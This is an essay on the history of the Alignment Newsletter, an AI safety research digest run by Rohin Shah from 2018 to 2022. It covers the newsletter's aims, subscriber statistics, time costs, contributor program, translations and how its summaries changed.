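# The Alignment Newsletter: its aims at launch in 2018 and how they fared

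## From internal paper summaries to a public newsletter, 2018

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter, an email digest of research, as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Alignment Newsletter*, an index of the issues on the discussion site LessWrong, Shah (2018) called it "a weekly publication with recent content relevant to AI alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. The first public issue came out on 9 April 2018 and the last, number 173, in July 2022. Each issue linked to new papers, blog posts and news. The more important items also had a short summary and the summarizer's opinion.

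Shah began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2014, working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to *Rohin Shah*, a short biography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), he joined the center in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018) introduced him as working there with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. He later said that he had started the newsletter while still new to the field.

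CHAI was also new. It opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Russell, with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. One reason Open Philanthropy gave for the grant was that an academic center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). The center didn't hire its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, until March 2018.

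### Why new work was hard to follow

The news of Critch's job appeared in MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018), the monthly bulletin of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety organization. The bulletin is a fair sample of the help available to readers at the time. Its "News and links" section listed a new OpenAI paper on interpretable machine learning and two posts by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one on surveillance and one on whether AI progress will be sudden. Each got only a title or a single line, with nothing about what it argued or who would benefit from reading it.

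Finding work to include took substantial effort. Shah gathered items from other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sifting new preprints. One of the first public issues, from April 2018, had 21 items of many kinds, including OpenAI's newly published charter, several machine learning preprints, posts by Christiano, a programmer's account of trying to reproduce a published result, an introduction to voting theory and a news story about a Chinese startup. An academic search engine would have found the preprints but missed much of the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* describes the field as "highly dynamic" and notes that a bird's-eye view of it is often hard to get.

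### From a seminar suggestion to a launch

According to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2019), the newsletter grew out of a suggestion at a CHAI seminar that members take turns finding new research papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for doing that, so he offered to do it alone. He was also summarizing papers for his own notes, and he reasoned that sending quick summaries and saying when each paper was worth reading would save his colleagues even more time.

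The emails soon proved useful, and with a wider readership, one person's reading could spare many more people the search. Shah still kept the newsletter inside CHAI for a little under two months while he changed the format. The first public issue, on 9 April, went to two addresses, his own and a test recipient's. He announced the newsletter on LessWrong the same day, and 141 people were on the list by the second issue. He also put public versions of five internal emails in the archive, so newcomers could read back over roughly two months of work.

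Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, notes that the announcement left it unclear whether CHAI was officially producing the public version. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) later described the newsletter as "incubated". That fits Shah's account of a personal project that began as a service to colleagues, with the center as its first audience.

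The announcement said little about the newsletter's aims. The reason it gave for going public was that people at CHAI had found the emails useful. Shah described the aims more fully in a retrospective a year later. As he remembered it, the goal was to give technical AI safety researchers a list of the relevant readings published each week and help them decide whether to read each one. The main benefit he had in mind was that researchers would learn more about the field outside their own subfield.

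In a notice of 23 April 2018 in its *News RSS feed*, CHAI described the newsletter's audience more broadly, as "everyone involved in AI Safety", but Shah's narrower description better reflects how he wrote. He mostly addressed technical safety researchers and relied on jargon and intuitions that he did not explain, though he tried to stay intelligible to people in mainstream AI and people at MIRI, who used quite different vocabularies. Policy researchers would have found the newsletter harder to follow.

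### How an issue was made

Before the first public issue, Shah built a spreadsheet to keep track of his own reading, replacing an older Google document. He wrote a script that turned its rows into the week's newsletter. He came to regard the spreadsheet as the real product. In the retrospective, he suggested that readers think of him as the keeper of a giant list of alignment papers who "incidentally also sends out a changelog" every week.

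He preferred general-purpose parts to a tool made for newsletters because he could alter them. The script could check for mistakes, for instance by raising an error if a row had an opinion but no summary. When other people began to write summaries in the autumn of 2018, he added a column for the summarizer's name and changed a few lines of code. The script could also produce two editions from the same rows, which mattered for his policy on criticism.

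The April issue with 21 items opened with three highlights, the items Shah most wanted people to see: the OpenAI charter, the account of reproducing a result, and the voting theory primer. He sorted the rest into categories, partly to break up what he called "a giant wall of text". Technical alignment came first, with subheadings such as interpretability (understanding what goes on inside an AI system) and reward learning theory. Near-term concerns, strategy and policy, AI capabilities, and news followed. Each highlight was repeated under its category, with a pointer back to the top. Rosie Campbell, who worked at CHAI, recommended the highlights to readers short of time in *Ai Newsletters* (Campbell, 2018).

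Only eight of the 21 items had both a summary and an opinion. Nine were bare links, and for three more Shah referred readers to Import AI, a more general AI newsletter, adding his own opinion to one. He had started passing on some links without comment during the internal period, because by the fourth email he had found that he could not summarize everything he collected.

Some topics had more bare links than others, and none of the three items under agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoning agents, had a summary. Shah admitted a year later that he often left out good work in that area because he found it hard to understand. This was a gap in a newsletter meant to help researchers follow work outside their own subfield, and it arose because one person did nearly all the reading.

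### One entry, and what a reader could do with it

The entry on *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Abhinav Verma and colleagues, is a good example of the full format. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The resulting policy, its rule for choosing actions, is usually a neural network, which people cannot easily read. Verma and colleagues wanted the policy to be a short computer program instead.

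Shah's summary explained how the researchers found a program that could perform a task. They defined a space of possible programs and searched it for the one that earned the most reward. They also trained an ordinary neural network on the task and used it to steer the search towards the program whose outputs were closest to the network's. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the program drove almost as well as the network on the training task and much better on a track that was new to both. A person can also read the program to see what it does, and engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that it has some property. Neural networks are often too large for such proofs.

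In the opinion that followed, Shah said he wanted people to read the paper but immediately added that he was biased, since he had begun his PhD in program synthesis and had thought about the area a lot. He expected that AI systems would need some built-in preference for program-like solutions to cope well with new situations, and he took the paper as some evidence for this. It was also the first work he knew of that made learned policies look like simple programs.

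The entry gave researchers enough information to decide whether to read the paper. Somebody working on interpretability would learn that the method was new, at least to Shah, and performed only slightly worse. Somebody who cared only about much larger systems would see that the evidence came from a racing game, and could stop there. The entry gave no numbers, so readers had to open the paper to find out how much worse "almost as well" was. Shah also didn't discuss whether the search would still work on harder tasks, which is the obvious worry about the approach. The entry therefore couldn't replace the paper, but Shah wasn't offering a substitute at launch. He later made some summaries long enough to replace the original.

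Other opinions in the same issue were closer to reading advice. Shah thought that people who regularly did deep reinforcement learning research would probably get little from the account of reproducing a result, but that everyone else should read it to see what such research is really like. He wrote that a post in which Christiano defined "AI alignment" was short and readable, but that anyone who agreed with the summary might not get much more from it. Abstracts seldom include this kind of advice, because researchers have little reason to tell people that they can skip a paper.

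### The private trial

Shah tested the newsletter on colleagues first because he thought a weak launch would hurt later projects as well as his own. He saw "people's willingness to try out new things" as a limited resource shared by everyone with a new project. If two to five alignment newsletters had already started and fizzled out, he argued, people would have expected the next one to fail too and would not have subscribed. For the same reason, he privately committed to keep going for at least six months.

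Standard startup advice also says to test a product early and improve it quickly. Shah was not sure how far his approach differed, but he wanted to plan more before using up any of the public's patience. He thought startups had no reason to worry about that and faced fierce competition.

The trial improved the newsletter by leading to the addition of bare links and more sorting into categories. But the readers were all members of Shah's own center, so he could learn from their reactions whether the emails saved time for people like them, and much less about how strangers would respond. His one regret about the preparation was that he had not studied newsletters like Import AI more closely. He thought he might then have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the beginning, instead of after a couple of months. He also warned that he was surely rationalizing some of his early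 choices with hindsight. This applies to his whole theory of a common resource, which is sensible, but nobody can check how much of it he had in mind in February 2018.

### No strong criticism

Shah also decided early on to keep strong criticism of particular research out of the public newsletter. His first reason was that his criticisms were often too harsh or rested on a misunderstanding. If he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he predicted with about 90% probability that his opinion would improve once he had talked to the authors. He thought any outside summarizer should expect the same, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they manage to write down.

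The 90% is an estimate, and Shah gave no tally of cases behind it. It also covers only the direction of change, so an opinion could improve and still be low. Talking to an author may raise one's opinion for reasons other than better understanding, since it is harder to think badly of work after an hour with a likeable person who believes in it. But even a much lower figure would support some caution from a student who was new to the field and had a week to cover twenty items.

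He had other reasons too. Many people in a small field would read the newsletter, so a mistaken verdict could spread through the field as an information cascade, with each person taking the others' agreement as evidence. He preferred to present views he disagreed with as well as he could, rather than attack what would inevitably be a caricature of them. He also did not want to alienate people.

The rule left room for disagreement. In the April issue, Shah wrote that a post by Stuart Armstrong on corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) felt to him like a misunderstanding of the idea as Christiano used it. He also said he was mostly confused by the analysis in part of a post by Wei Dai, though he thought it addressed an important open question. But he did not argue at length that a piece of work was bad.

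Shah conceded that this had drawbacks. Because he was not saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or leave a wrong impression, and he considered that a real loss. Disagreement is also one of the main ways a field makes progress, because it exposes confusions and lets people combine what they know. This worried him less, because that progress could happen outside the newsletter, and he voiced stronger objections in conversation, in emails and on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong. He suspected that a newsletter with open arguments would be more fun to read and would attract more readers, but he did not know whether a larger readership would be good. One reader commented under the retrospective that the restraint was sensible for a newsletter and gave him less of an urge to correct anything.

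Shah believed that the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature because authors oversell their work. Many papers aim to impress, he argued, and even honest authors write up the ideas they already think important. An opinion from somebody who did not do the work was supposed to correct for that. But if the outsider holds back his most negative judgments, the correction is weakest for the papers that need it most, a harder problem that Shah's defense does not quite address. A researcher deciding what to skip would have found those judgments useful, even at some risk of error.

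Shah included strong critiques in a private edition for his colleagues at CHAI and removed them from the public one. His colleagues could therefore tell whether he thought a paper was mediocre or badly mistaken, but outside subscribers who saw only a lukewarm opinion or a bare link could not.

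## What the first year showed, April 2019

Shah wrote *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* in April 2019, after 52 issues, to work out whether the newsletter was worth his time and whether to change it. He had good figures for how many people received it and how long it took to make. He knew much less about what readers did with it, and he warned at the start of his discussion of its impact that he had no firm answer on whether the benefits outweighed the downsides.

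### Where the subscribers came from

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Typically, just over half of them (about 450 people) opened an issue, and 10–15% (90 to 130 people) clicked a link in it. Shah understood these rates to be very high for a mailing list, but he suspected that online shops lower the average because they have reason to send a great many emails. The figures exclude anyone who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

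In most weeks up to 25 people joined. Seven weeks brought more than that, and together they account for 520 subscribers.

| Between issues | New subscribers | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 139 | The launch announcement |
| 3 and 4 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| 14 and 15 | 77 | None, though he thought he had known at the time |
| 16 and 17 | 112 | A tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favorite newsletters |
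| 17 and 18 | 29 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's moderators featuring issue 13 |
| 18 and 19 | 37 | After-effects of the previous two weeks |
| 30 and 31 | 36 | Rosie Campbell's blog post |

The launch announcement brought in 229 people, if Shah was right about the fourth issue. He could not explain why only seven had joined in the week between. Recommendations and features by other people brought in about 214 more, half of them through Brundage's tweet.

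Shah did nothing to publicize the newsletter after the announcement. He doubted that publicity would reach the right people, because the newsletter was technical and assumed the basic arguments about AI safety. A few readers had told him, though, that it was reasonably easy to follow. The newsletter kept growing, with about 200 people joining in the five months after Campbell's *Ai Newsletters*, or roughly nine a week. Shah attributed this to word of mouth.

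Over the year the open and click-through rates fell, while the numbers of opens and clicks rose. Shah guessed that the keenest people had signed up first and later subscribers were a little less interested. Older subscribers might also have been getting bored without unsubscribing. At first he thought this effect was negligible, because the rates had held steady for some months, but then he noticed that people who came by word of mouth might be keener and hide it. Data on individual subscribers could have settled the question, but he wrote that he did not care enough to check. It is a pity he didn't, because the early subscribers probably included many of the researchers he was writing for, and whether they were still reading is close to what he most wanted to know.

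### Who the readers were

Shah estimated that even if most people working on AI safety, whether in technical research or in strategy and policy, had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. By that estimate, at least three quarters of subscribers came from outside the field.

To find out more, he looked up 25 random subscribers. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. By his count, six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), four were part of the existential risk community, three were students, three were interested in both AI and existential risk, two were AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk, and two were involved with AI startups. He could not easily find the other five.

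The sample is too small to say much about proportions, since six in 25 is compatible with a true share from about a tenth to nearly a half. The four people from the existential risk community would scale up to about 140 subscribers, which fits Shah's estimate for the field, but his categories do not separate people who worked on safety from people who only worried about it. Shah was most struck by how hard it was to see why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed.

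The outsiders' interest surprised him because he knew he left a lot of jargon unexplained. He guessed that they included people who followed AI safety as an intellectual interest, technical researchers who cared about fairness or bias, and non-technical researchers who wanted to know what AI could do. He found only one explanation for their interest plausible, that he had misjudged how difficult the newsletter was. The others he considered were that readers might get a useful gist without following everything, use the newsletter only to find papers, get an illusion of understanding from the summaries, or enjoy feeling part of an elite who could read the jargon.

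Several of the people who replied to him were such outsiders, and their accounts mostly support the idea that these readers could get a useful gist. One was not seriously involved in AI research and did not understand most entries in detail, but wanted to keep an eye on the field in case they took it up in a few years. A self-described relative layperson got something from occasional entries, usually ones that used an analogy or model from a more familiar subject. A second-year college student looked up whatever the summaries left unclear and had begun to build knowledge that way. The student also laughed at the theory about an elite, but admitted that it might be true of at least one subscriber.

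Another commenter tried to estimate the number of subscribers from the size of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. A yearly survey of the movement drew about 2,500 responses. If the movement had 10,000 members, 16% of them put AI risk first and half of those were considering a career in it, roughly 1,000 people would have a reason to subscribe. Shah found this roughly plausible, but from his own experience he would have guessed that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. The close match with 889 is partly luck, because the commenter thought the survey reached anywhere from 10% to 70% of the movement, and that range alone gives between about 290 and 2,000 people.

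### What Shah thought the newsletter achieved

Shah listed five possible benefits:

- Technical researchers would learn about areas of the field outside their own subfield.
- Newcomers could build up their knowledge without a mentor.
- AI safety would gain a better reputation, especially among mainstream AI researchers, who would see a higher standard of discussion than usual.
- Shah and CHAI would earn a reputation that gave people good reason to listen to them later.
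- Subscribers who worked on neither long-term safety nor policy would get something out of it too.

He was most certain about the benefit to his reputation. He had expected little of it at launch because he had not thought the newsletter would grow so large, but by 2019 he was best known for it. He had also expected the newsletter to help newcomers only a little, and was now less certain of that. The remaining subscribers made up much of the readership, but he counted their benefit as zero because he knew so little about what they gained.

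He still thought most of the newsletter's value came from broadening what researchers knew. He was also least sure of this benefit, and considered it "entirely possible" that the newsletter did not provide it at all.

At launch, Shah had offered a list of readings and help in choosing among them, which is not quite the same as broadening researchers' knowledge. He treated the reading advice as a means to that wider knowledge, but a reader can get either without the other. An interpretability researcher might use the newsletter to skip a few weak interpretability papers and learn nothing about other areas. A colleague might learn the main idea of a reward learning paper from Shah's summary and never need advice on whether to read the paper. By April 2019 Shah often wrote for readers like that colleague. He roughly aimed to make his summary of a paper more useful than its abstract, introduction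 and conclusion.

This change makes the click-through rate hard to interpret. A reader who doesn't click may have found the issue dull, or may have learned everything they wanted from the summary.

### What it cost

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, or about 780 hours over 52 issues, which is within his own total of 700–800. Some of these were what he called "extra hours", which he spent only because the newsletter existed. He would have done the rest of the reading and summarizing anyway. At first only four or five hours a week were extra, because he wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit. By April 2019 he was less inclined to read so much, and the figure was eight to ten. If the change came halfway through the year, the extra hours total 312 to 390, within his estimate of 300–400.

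So the newsletter was keeping Shah from roughly twice as much other work each week, although he was spending no more time on it. His totals exclude the two to five hours per issue contributed jointly by two other writers, who had joined in the autumn.

The extra hours were a lot for a PhD student. They came to about as many as Shah had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, posts and talks. One project was about inferring people's preferences from the state of the world, and the other was about learning their biases.

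Shah did not try to express the benefits in hours, but a rough calculation suggests that if 100 to 200 researchers read the newsletter, it would make up for the 300–400 extra hours of his time by saving each of them between one and a half and four hours over the year. Anyone who had been searching blogs, Twitter and preprint sites on their own could easily save that much. The calculation assumes that these researchers did read the newsletter, leaves out the time they spent on it, and treats an hour of Shah's time as equal to an hour of anyone else's.

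Shah judged that the reputational effects alone would not justify the time he spent on the newsletter. But enough people in the field thanked him that he concluded it must be giving them something, even if he could not say quite what. His best guess was that it provided a lot of value and was worth writing in expectation, but he saw a non-negligible chance that he would change his mind if he understood what readers were getting from it.

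The thanks Shah received are weaker evidence than he took them to be, since people who get little from a free newsletter seldom write to tell its author. Some researchers clearly valued the newsletter, but he had no idea how many.

### Why so few readers commented

Shah attributed much of his uncertainty to a lack of feedback. Apart from one CHAI colleague he often talked with, he got a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. He thought the lack of feedback was also the main reason he knew of so few mistakes.

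Shah's index of the issues on LessWrong supports his account. Of the first 52 issues, 34 have no comments. The other 18 have 67 in total, including Shah's own replies and anything people added later, and 26 of the 67 are on issues 13 and 48. Issue 13 was the one LessWrong's moderators had featured, so more people probably saw it. Comments are more common on the later issues, appearing on 12 of the last 16 compared with six of the first 36. The retrospective, in which Shah asked for comments, has 31.

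He accepted that subscribers might not think of replying to an email, but that didn't explain the lack of responses on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter. People might be treating the newsletter as a list of links, which would give them little to discuss, though he was fairly confident that many also valued the summaries and opinions. Perhaps what he wrote was reasonable, since someone online would surely have objected otherwise. But if he was only repeating what readers already believed, he might be accomplishing nothing. He thought it most likely that he told people things they didn't know but agreed with once they read them. This also bothered him, because he shared the intuition of Raemon, a LessWrong writer, that people don't learn much this way.

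Readers had more practical explanations. One who had commented a few times thought too few people would see a comment to make it worth writing. Email subscribers would miss it, and people who came across it on a forum might not care about that paper. This reader suggested giving each important paper its own page on the Alignment Forum, with Shah's summary and opinion, and letting people correct summaries before the email went out. Shah expected very few others to comment on such pages but thought them worth trying. Other readers told him to ask for feedback in every issue or hold a monthly feedback week. Their explanations don't depend on assumptions about what subscribers believed, and they fit the number of replies Shah got as soon as he asked.

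The reader who proposed separate pages also relied on the newsletter to keep up with the whole field, writing that without it "I don't know how I would find all the new relevant papers". Another found both the summaries and the opinions extremely helpful and thought the time spent on past issues was very well used. Shah had offered this service at launch, and these comments are the best direct evidence from the first year that he was providing it. But they come from people who liked the newsletter enough to read a long post about it and reply.

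Other commenters read only parts of the newsletter. One asked for a yearly or quarterly digest of the most important papers, and Shah considered writing one every 25 issues, which would also let him check whether he still agreed with his earlier views. Another wondered whether serious readers subscribed by email while casual readers used LessWrong. Shah replied that many email subscribers skimmed too, and that he had said little about skimmers because he did not think he was adding much value for them.

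Shah hoped that a three-minute reader survey would tell him more. He asked people to fill it in at the top of the retrospective and again in issue 53, on 18 April, but he seems never to have published the results. Four months later, in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), he told potential writers that the work was "impactful" but referred them to the retrospective for the reasons, and he had written that before the survey answers came in. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he was as uncertain about the impact as before, and he launched a new survey without mentioning anything he had learned from the old one.

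### The risk of an information cascade

Apart from the time it took, Shah thought the newsletter had only one possible harm worth discussing. He believed nearly everyone in the field read it, so it could start an information cascade, a risk that had helped persuade him to avoid strong criticism.

He was not too worried. The newsletter contained so much that no single idea was likely to stick with everybody, so only big ideas that he kept repeating could spread that way. The most obvious example was his opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and after a year of newsletters that approach still seemed common among researchers. He also thought it very unlikely that existing researchers had adopted a big idea solely because others believed it, though they might give other people's views too much weight.

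The example shows that Shah had not persuaded the field to adopt his views, but opinion could still have moved considerably towards them. His argument also covers only existing researchers. Newcomers who used the newsletter in place of a mentor had less to check his opinions against, and they were among the people he hoped to help. The lack of comments made a cascade harder to detect, because readers who agreed with an opinion after thinking it through would be just as quiet as readers who had simply accepted it.

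One commenter considered the risk very low, because readers could see that the opinions were Shah's and not the authors', and because people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. The commenter also thought it would be a bad sign if nothing in the newsletter ever won wide agreement. Shah answered that he would be happy for his correct opinions to spread but worried about the wrong ones. He pointed out that many people believe news articles uncritically, even though they know they are reading a journalist's account. Those readers are mostly not experts, but he had a similar worry about researchers reading outside their own areas. He agreed that the field's alertness was very helpful and said it was his main reason for not worrying more, but he was not confident that it was enough.

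To fix this, the commenter suggested having more people write for the newsletter. Publishing two contributors' differing opinions on a paper would probably stop a cascade about it and remind readers to judge other papers for themselves. In April 2019 Shah was still doing most of the work, so readers seldom had a second opinion to compare with his.

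## Contributors, translation and a narrower selection, 2019 to 2021

Shah also wanted more writers because he could not keep up with the reading. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he wrote that the amount he wanted to cover had grown a lot, especially since the launch of the Alignment Forum. His ways of finding papers were also getting worse. Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic work, had almost stopped being useful, and Twitter kept showing him controversy.

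This was a problem for the spreadsheet in particular. Shah wanted it to be a fairly complete database of AI safety research that people could search when reviewing the literature. It was good on the subfields he knew best, but it had little on agent foundations and nothing from before 2018.

Two people were already helping. Richard Ngo had volunteered in September 2018 and wrote on a variety of topics. Dan Hendrycks, who later started his own safety newsletter, joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. Shah doubted that he could keep adding people this way, because coordinating them and maintaining quality took work. He considered paying a few writers who could put in more hours, letting anyone submit summaries while he wrote the opinions, and writing good guides for new summarizers.

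Rather than do any of these, he preferred in April 2019 to summarize a smaller share of the research and add links in the spreadsheet to papers he hadn't read. The newsletter was already so long that most people probably didn't read all of it, so he thought extra summaries would mainly make the database more complete, and he didn't consider that worth the trouble.

### The contributor program

Four months later Shah changed his mind. He had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send out, and the newsletter had become fortnightly. In the call for contributors on 21 August, he said that other work now seemed more important and that he no longer got as much out of reading papers.

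Shah wanted a publisher and several writers. The publisher would turn the finished summaries into an email, a job that took Shah about half an hour per issue. Ideally, the publisher would also handle design, publicity and tests of different versions. Writers would choose articles that interested them and write the summary and the opinion for each. Shah asked each writer for at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month. An expert in a neglected topic, such as formal verification, could instead agree to cover it for six months. Applicants had to write a sample entry, which he expected to take one to four hours. He thought he could get a grant to pay people but had not arranged one.

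Shah also hoped that new writers would correct his own bias. He had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and found it harder to read a post from its author's point of view. He expected to do worse than before on an Ideological Turing Test, in which someone tries to state an opposing position well enough to pass as one of its supporters. He thought that the newsletter would reflect a wider range of opinions with more writers.

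By 28 September, according to CHAI, the newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and optional pay for everyone who helped. Georg Arndt of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had taken over as publisher. Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, later helped organize the newsletter.

The newsletter then returned to a weekly schedule. Shah had taken about 18 weeks to publish the nine issues after issue 53, which came out on 18 April 2019. The last of those nine, issue 62, mentioned the call for contributors. The next 83 issues, up to issue 145 on 9 April 2021, took about 85 weeks. By then Shah had forgotten the fortnightly period, and he rediscovered it when he wondered why the newsletter's third anniversary had not fallen on issue 157.

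The program sometimes gave readers the second opinion they had lacked in the first year. In issue 105, from 2020, a contributor credited as Nicholas summarized *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, in which David Roodman fitted a model of economic growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Growth had sped up so much over that period that extrapolating the trend gives infinite output by about 2047. Nicholas didn't know what to conclude, because steady exponential growth fits the past 70 years quite well. Shah added that he found explosive growth plausible, even though it sounded crazy.

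By the three-year retrospective of April 2021, Shah was again producing most of the content. He counted nine other people who could in theory contribute, the six he had recruited and three earlier writers, but more than half had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote only occasionally.

Shah still considered the program a success. The newsletter had become weekly again, he spent less time on it, training people had been even easier than he expected, and most of the recruits wrote a fair number of good summaries before drifting away. Continuing the program would have required finding new people periodically, and he chose not to because he now covered less and the newsletter had become more about his own views. He was still happy to take on anyone willing to commit to about 20 summaries.

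The figures support him on the schedule and his workload. But his list of successes doesn't include the wider range of opinions he had hoped for in 2019, and he lost the main way of getting it when the program ended. In the call he had also put the chance of the arrangement becoming long-term at about 80%. It worked for long enough to clear a bottleneck, which was useful but less than he had hoped for.

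### The Mandarin and audio versions

By April 2019, Xiaohu Zhu had offered to translate the newsletter into Mandarin. Shah copied the translations to the newsletter's main page and hoped that more AI researchers in China would read the newsletter. According to a short Foresight Institute biography, *2021 fellow zhu xiaohu*, Zhu founded University AI, which trains individuals and large companies in China, and had been looking into the safety of advanced AI since 2016. He was also building a research team.

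Nobody seems to have published a count of the translated issues, the date of the last one or any readership figures. According to the biography, Zhu translated newsletters by Shah, Ngo, Hendrycks and Cody Wild. Wild was not yet a contributor at the time of the first retrospective, so the translations must have continued after April 2019. In an online discussion that began in 2022, Zhu wrote that he had "made Alignment Newsletter sync", which probably means he had caught up with the English issues. It isn't clear whether he had translated every issue by then.

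There is no direct evidence of readers in China. Vael Gates, who compiled reading lists for AI researchers, included the Mandarin version among resources on AI safety in China, so at least one person outside the project was recommending it. Shah also spoke in a lecture series that its organizer, Concordia, described as the first on AI alignment in China, but people could have come to hear him without having seen the newsletter.

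The translations may have had very few potential specialist readers. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post by one observer, describes the relevant Chinese forums as populated mostly by expats and people outside the country, with most posts in English. The observer knew of only one group in China doing technical alignment work, founded by Zhu. If that is roughly right, the translator was one of the few people in the country who did the kind of work Shah's intended readers did. Shah had hoped to reach AI researchers more generally, though, and the post gives little evidence of whether any of them came across the translations.

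Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded an audio version of the newsletter. It was running by the spring of 2020, and Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* carried Miles's recordings up to the 17-minute episode for the last issue, number 173, in July 2022. One listing of the podcast shows 100 episodes and 18 followers, but 100 may be the most the feed displays, and the follower count on a single service is almost no guide to the total audience. A reader who praised the newsletter in a comment on the first retrospective mentioned "reading (or listening to)" past issues.

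### More readers but no more clicks

The English email list kept growing without any publicity, and by April 2021 it had nearly three times as many subscribers as two years earlier.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | 4% |
| People clicking per issue | 89–133 | about 98 |
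| Clickers as a share of openers | 20–30% | about 10% |

Shah correctly pointed out that opens had risen a lot, which was the best news in the figures. He gave no number for clicks, which had stayed at around 100 per issue. If the people who opened the newsletter in 2021 had been as likely to click as those in 2019, there would have been between 190 and 285 clicks per issue.

He wasn't too worried and offered several explanations. One was natural attrition, as people's interests change and they stop opening the emails, filter them, or open and immediately close them. People who stop opening the emails lower the open rate, but that doesn't explain why those who still open them click so much less. Attrition could explain the drop in clicks only if it consisted largely of people who open an issue and immediately close it. If many did, the 950 opens overstate the number of readers.

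Shah also guessed that a lack of publicity had lowered the open rate, since new subscribers are probably more likely to open emails. This explains little of the change from 2019. There had been no publicity in the five months before the first retrospective either, and the list grew by about 1% a week both then and over the following two years. (Growth slowed later: Shah's list had passed 2,600 by May 2022.)

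His other two explanations fit the fall in clicks better. He had made his summaries more thorough, so readers had less need to open the originals, and he summarized fewer items, so readers were less likely to find one that interested them. Both changes would reduce clicks even among people who read every word, but the fall would be a good sign only if fuller summaries caused it. Comparing clicks on long and short summaries within the same issue might have helped separate the two effects, but Shah published no such comparison.

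At the beginning of the pandemic, the open rate alternated between less than 20% and more than 40%, and Shah had no idea why. Readers are unlikely to have lost and regained interest so regularly, so the cause was more likely a fault in delivery or measurement. The average of 39% may be accurate, but it is less reliable than the subscriber count.

### From advertisements to explanations

In the 2021 retrospective, Shah divided his summaries into advertisements and explanations. An advertisement gives the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the key insights that made the results possible, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers can learn those insights without opening the paper. He believed he had moved towards explanations over time. His summaries had probably become longer but fewer, so an issue was probably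 about as long as before.

The entry on Verma and colleagues' car-racing program, from April 2018, falls between the two, since it outlined the method but gave no numbers. Shah's entry in issue 173 on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, shows how much his summaries had changed by the end. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a language model larger and training it on more data. Shah began with the result. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and four times as much training data. It took the same amount of computation to train and did better on a wide variety of measures.

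At this point he told readers that they could safely skip to his opinion. For those who stayed, he worked through the mathematics. Suppose that the best number of parameters N and the best amount of data D each grow as a power of the computing budget C:

N = k₁ × Cᵃ and D = k₂ × Cᵇ, where k₁ and k₂ are constants.

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the exponents a and b must add up to 1. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them in three ways, and Shah explained the one he liked best. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and measured each model's error in predicting text. They fitted a parabola to the errors, and its lowest point gave the best size for that budget. Plotting these best sizes against the budgets gave a = 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.5 and 0.46 for a.

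If both exponents are about 0.5, a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about 3.2 times larger and use 3.2 times as much data, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. Earlier research had put the exponent for model size at 0.74, which would mean a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times as much data. A reader could follow this and check the arithmetic without opening the paper.

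Readers who rely on an explanation also pick up its mistakes. Shah wrote that existing models were "significantly overtrained", but Hoffmann and colleagues had found that they were undertrained, meaning too large for the amount of data they were trained on. The figures near this error make the right conclusion clear, but a reader who skipped to the opinion, as Shah suggested, would have read the wrong word and missed most of those figures.

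Shah regarded issues on a single topic as the extreme form of explanation. Issue 121 covered "bio anchors", a method of forecasting transformative AI by comparing the computation it might need with estimates drawn from biology. Issue 127 covered Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing how the world can divide into an agent and its environment. Issue 80 used interviews with relatively optimistic researchers, including Shah, to present arguments that AI might turn out safe by default. Shah's index lists 95 comments on issue 80, far more than on any other issue, compared with five on the bio anchors issue and none on the Cartesian frames issue. A full explanation was therefore not enough to start a discussion, and readers of issue 80 were apparently responding to its optimistic claim about the field's central worry.

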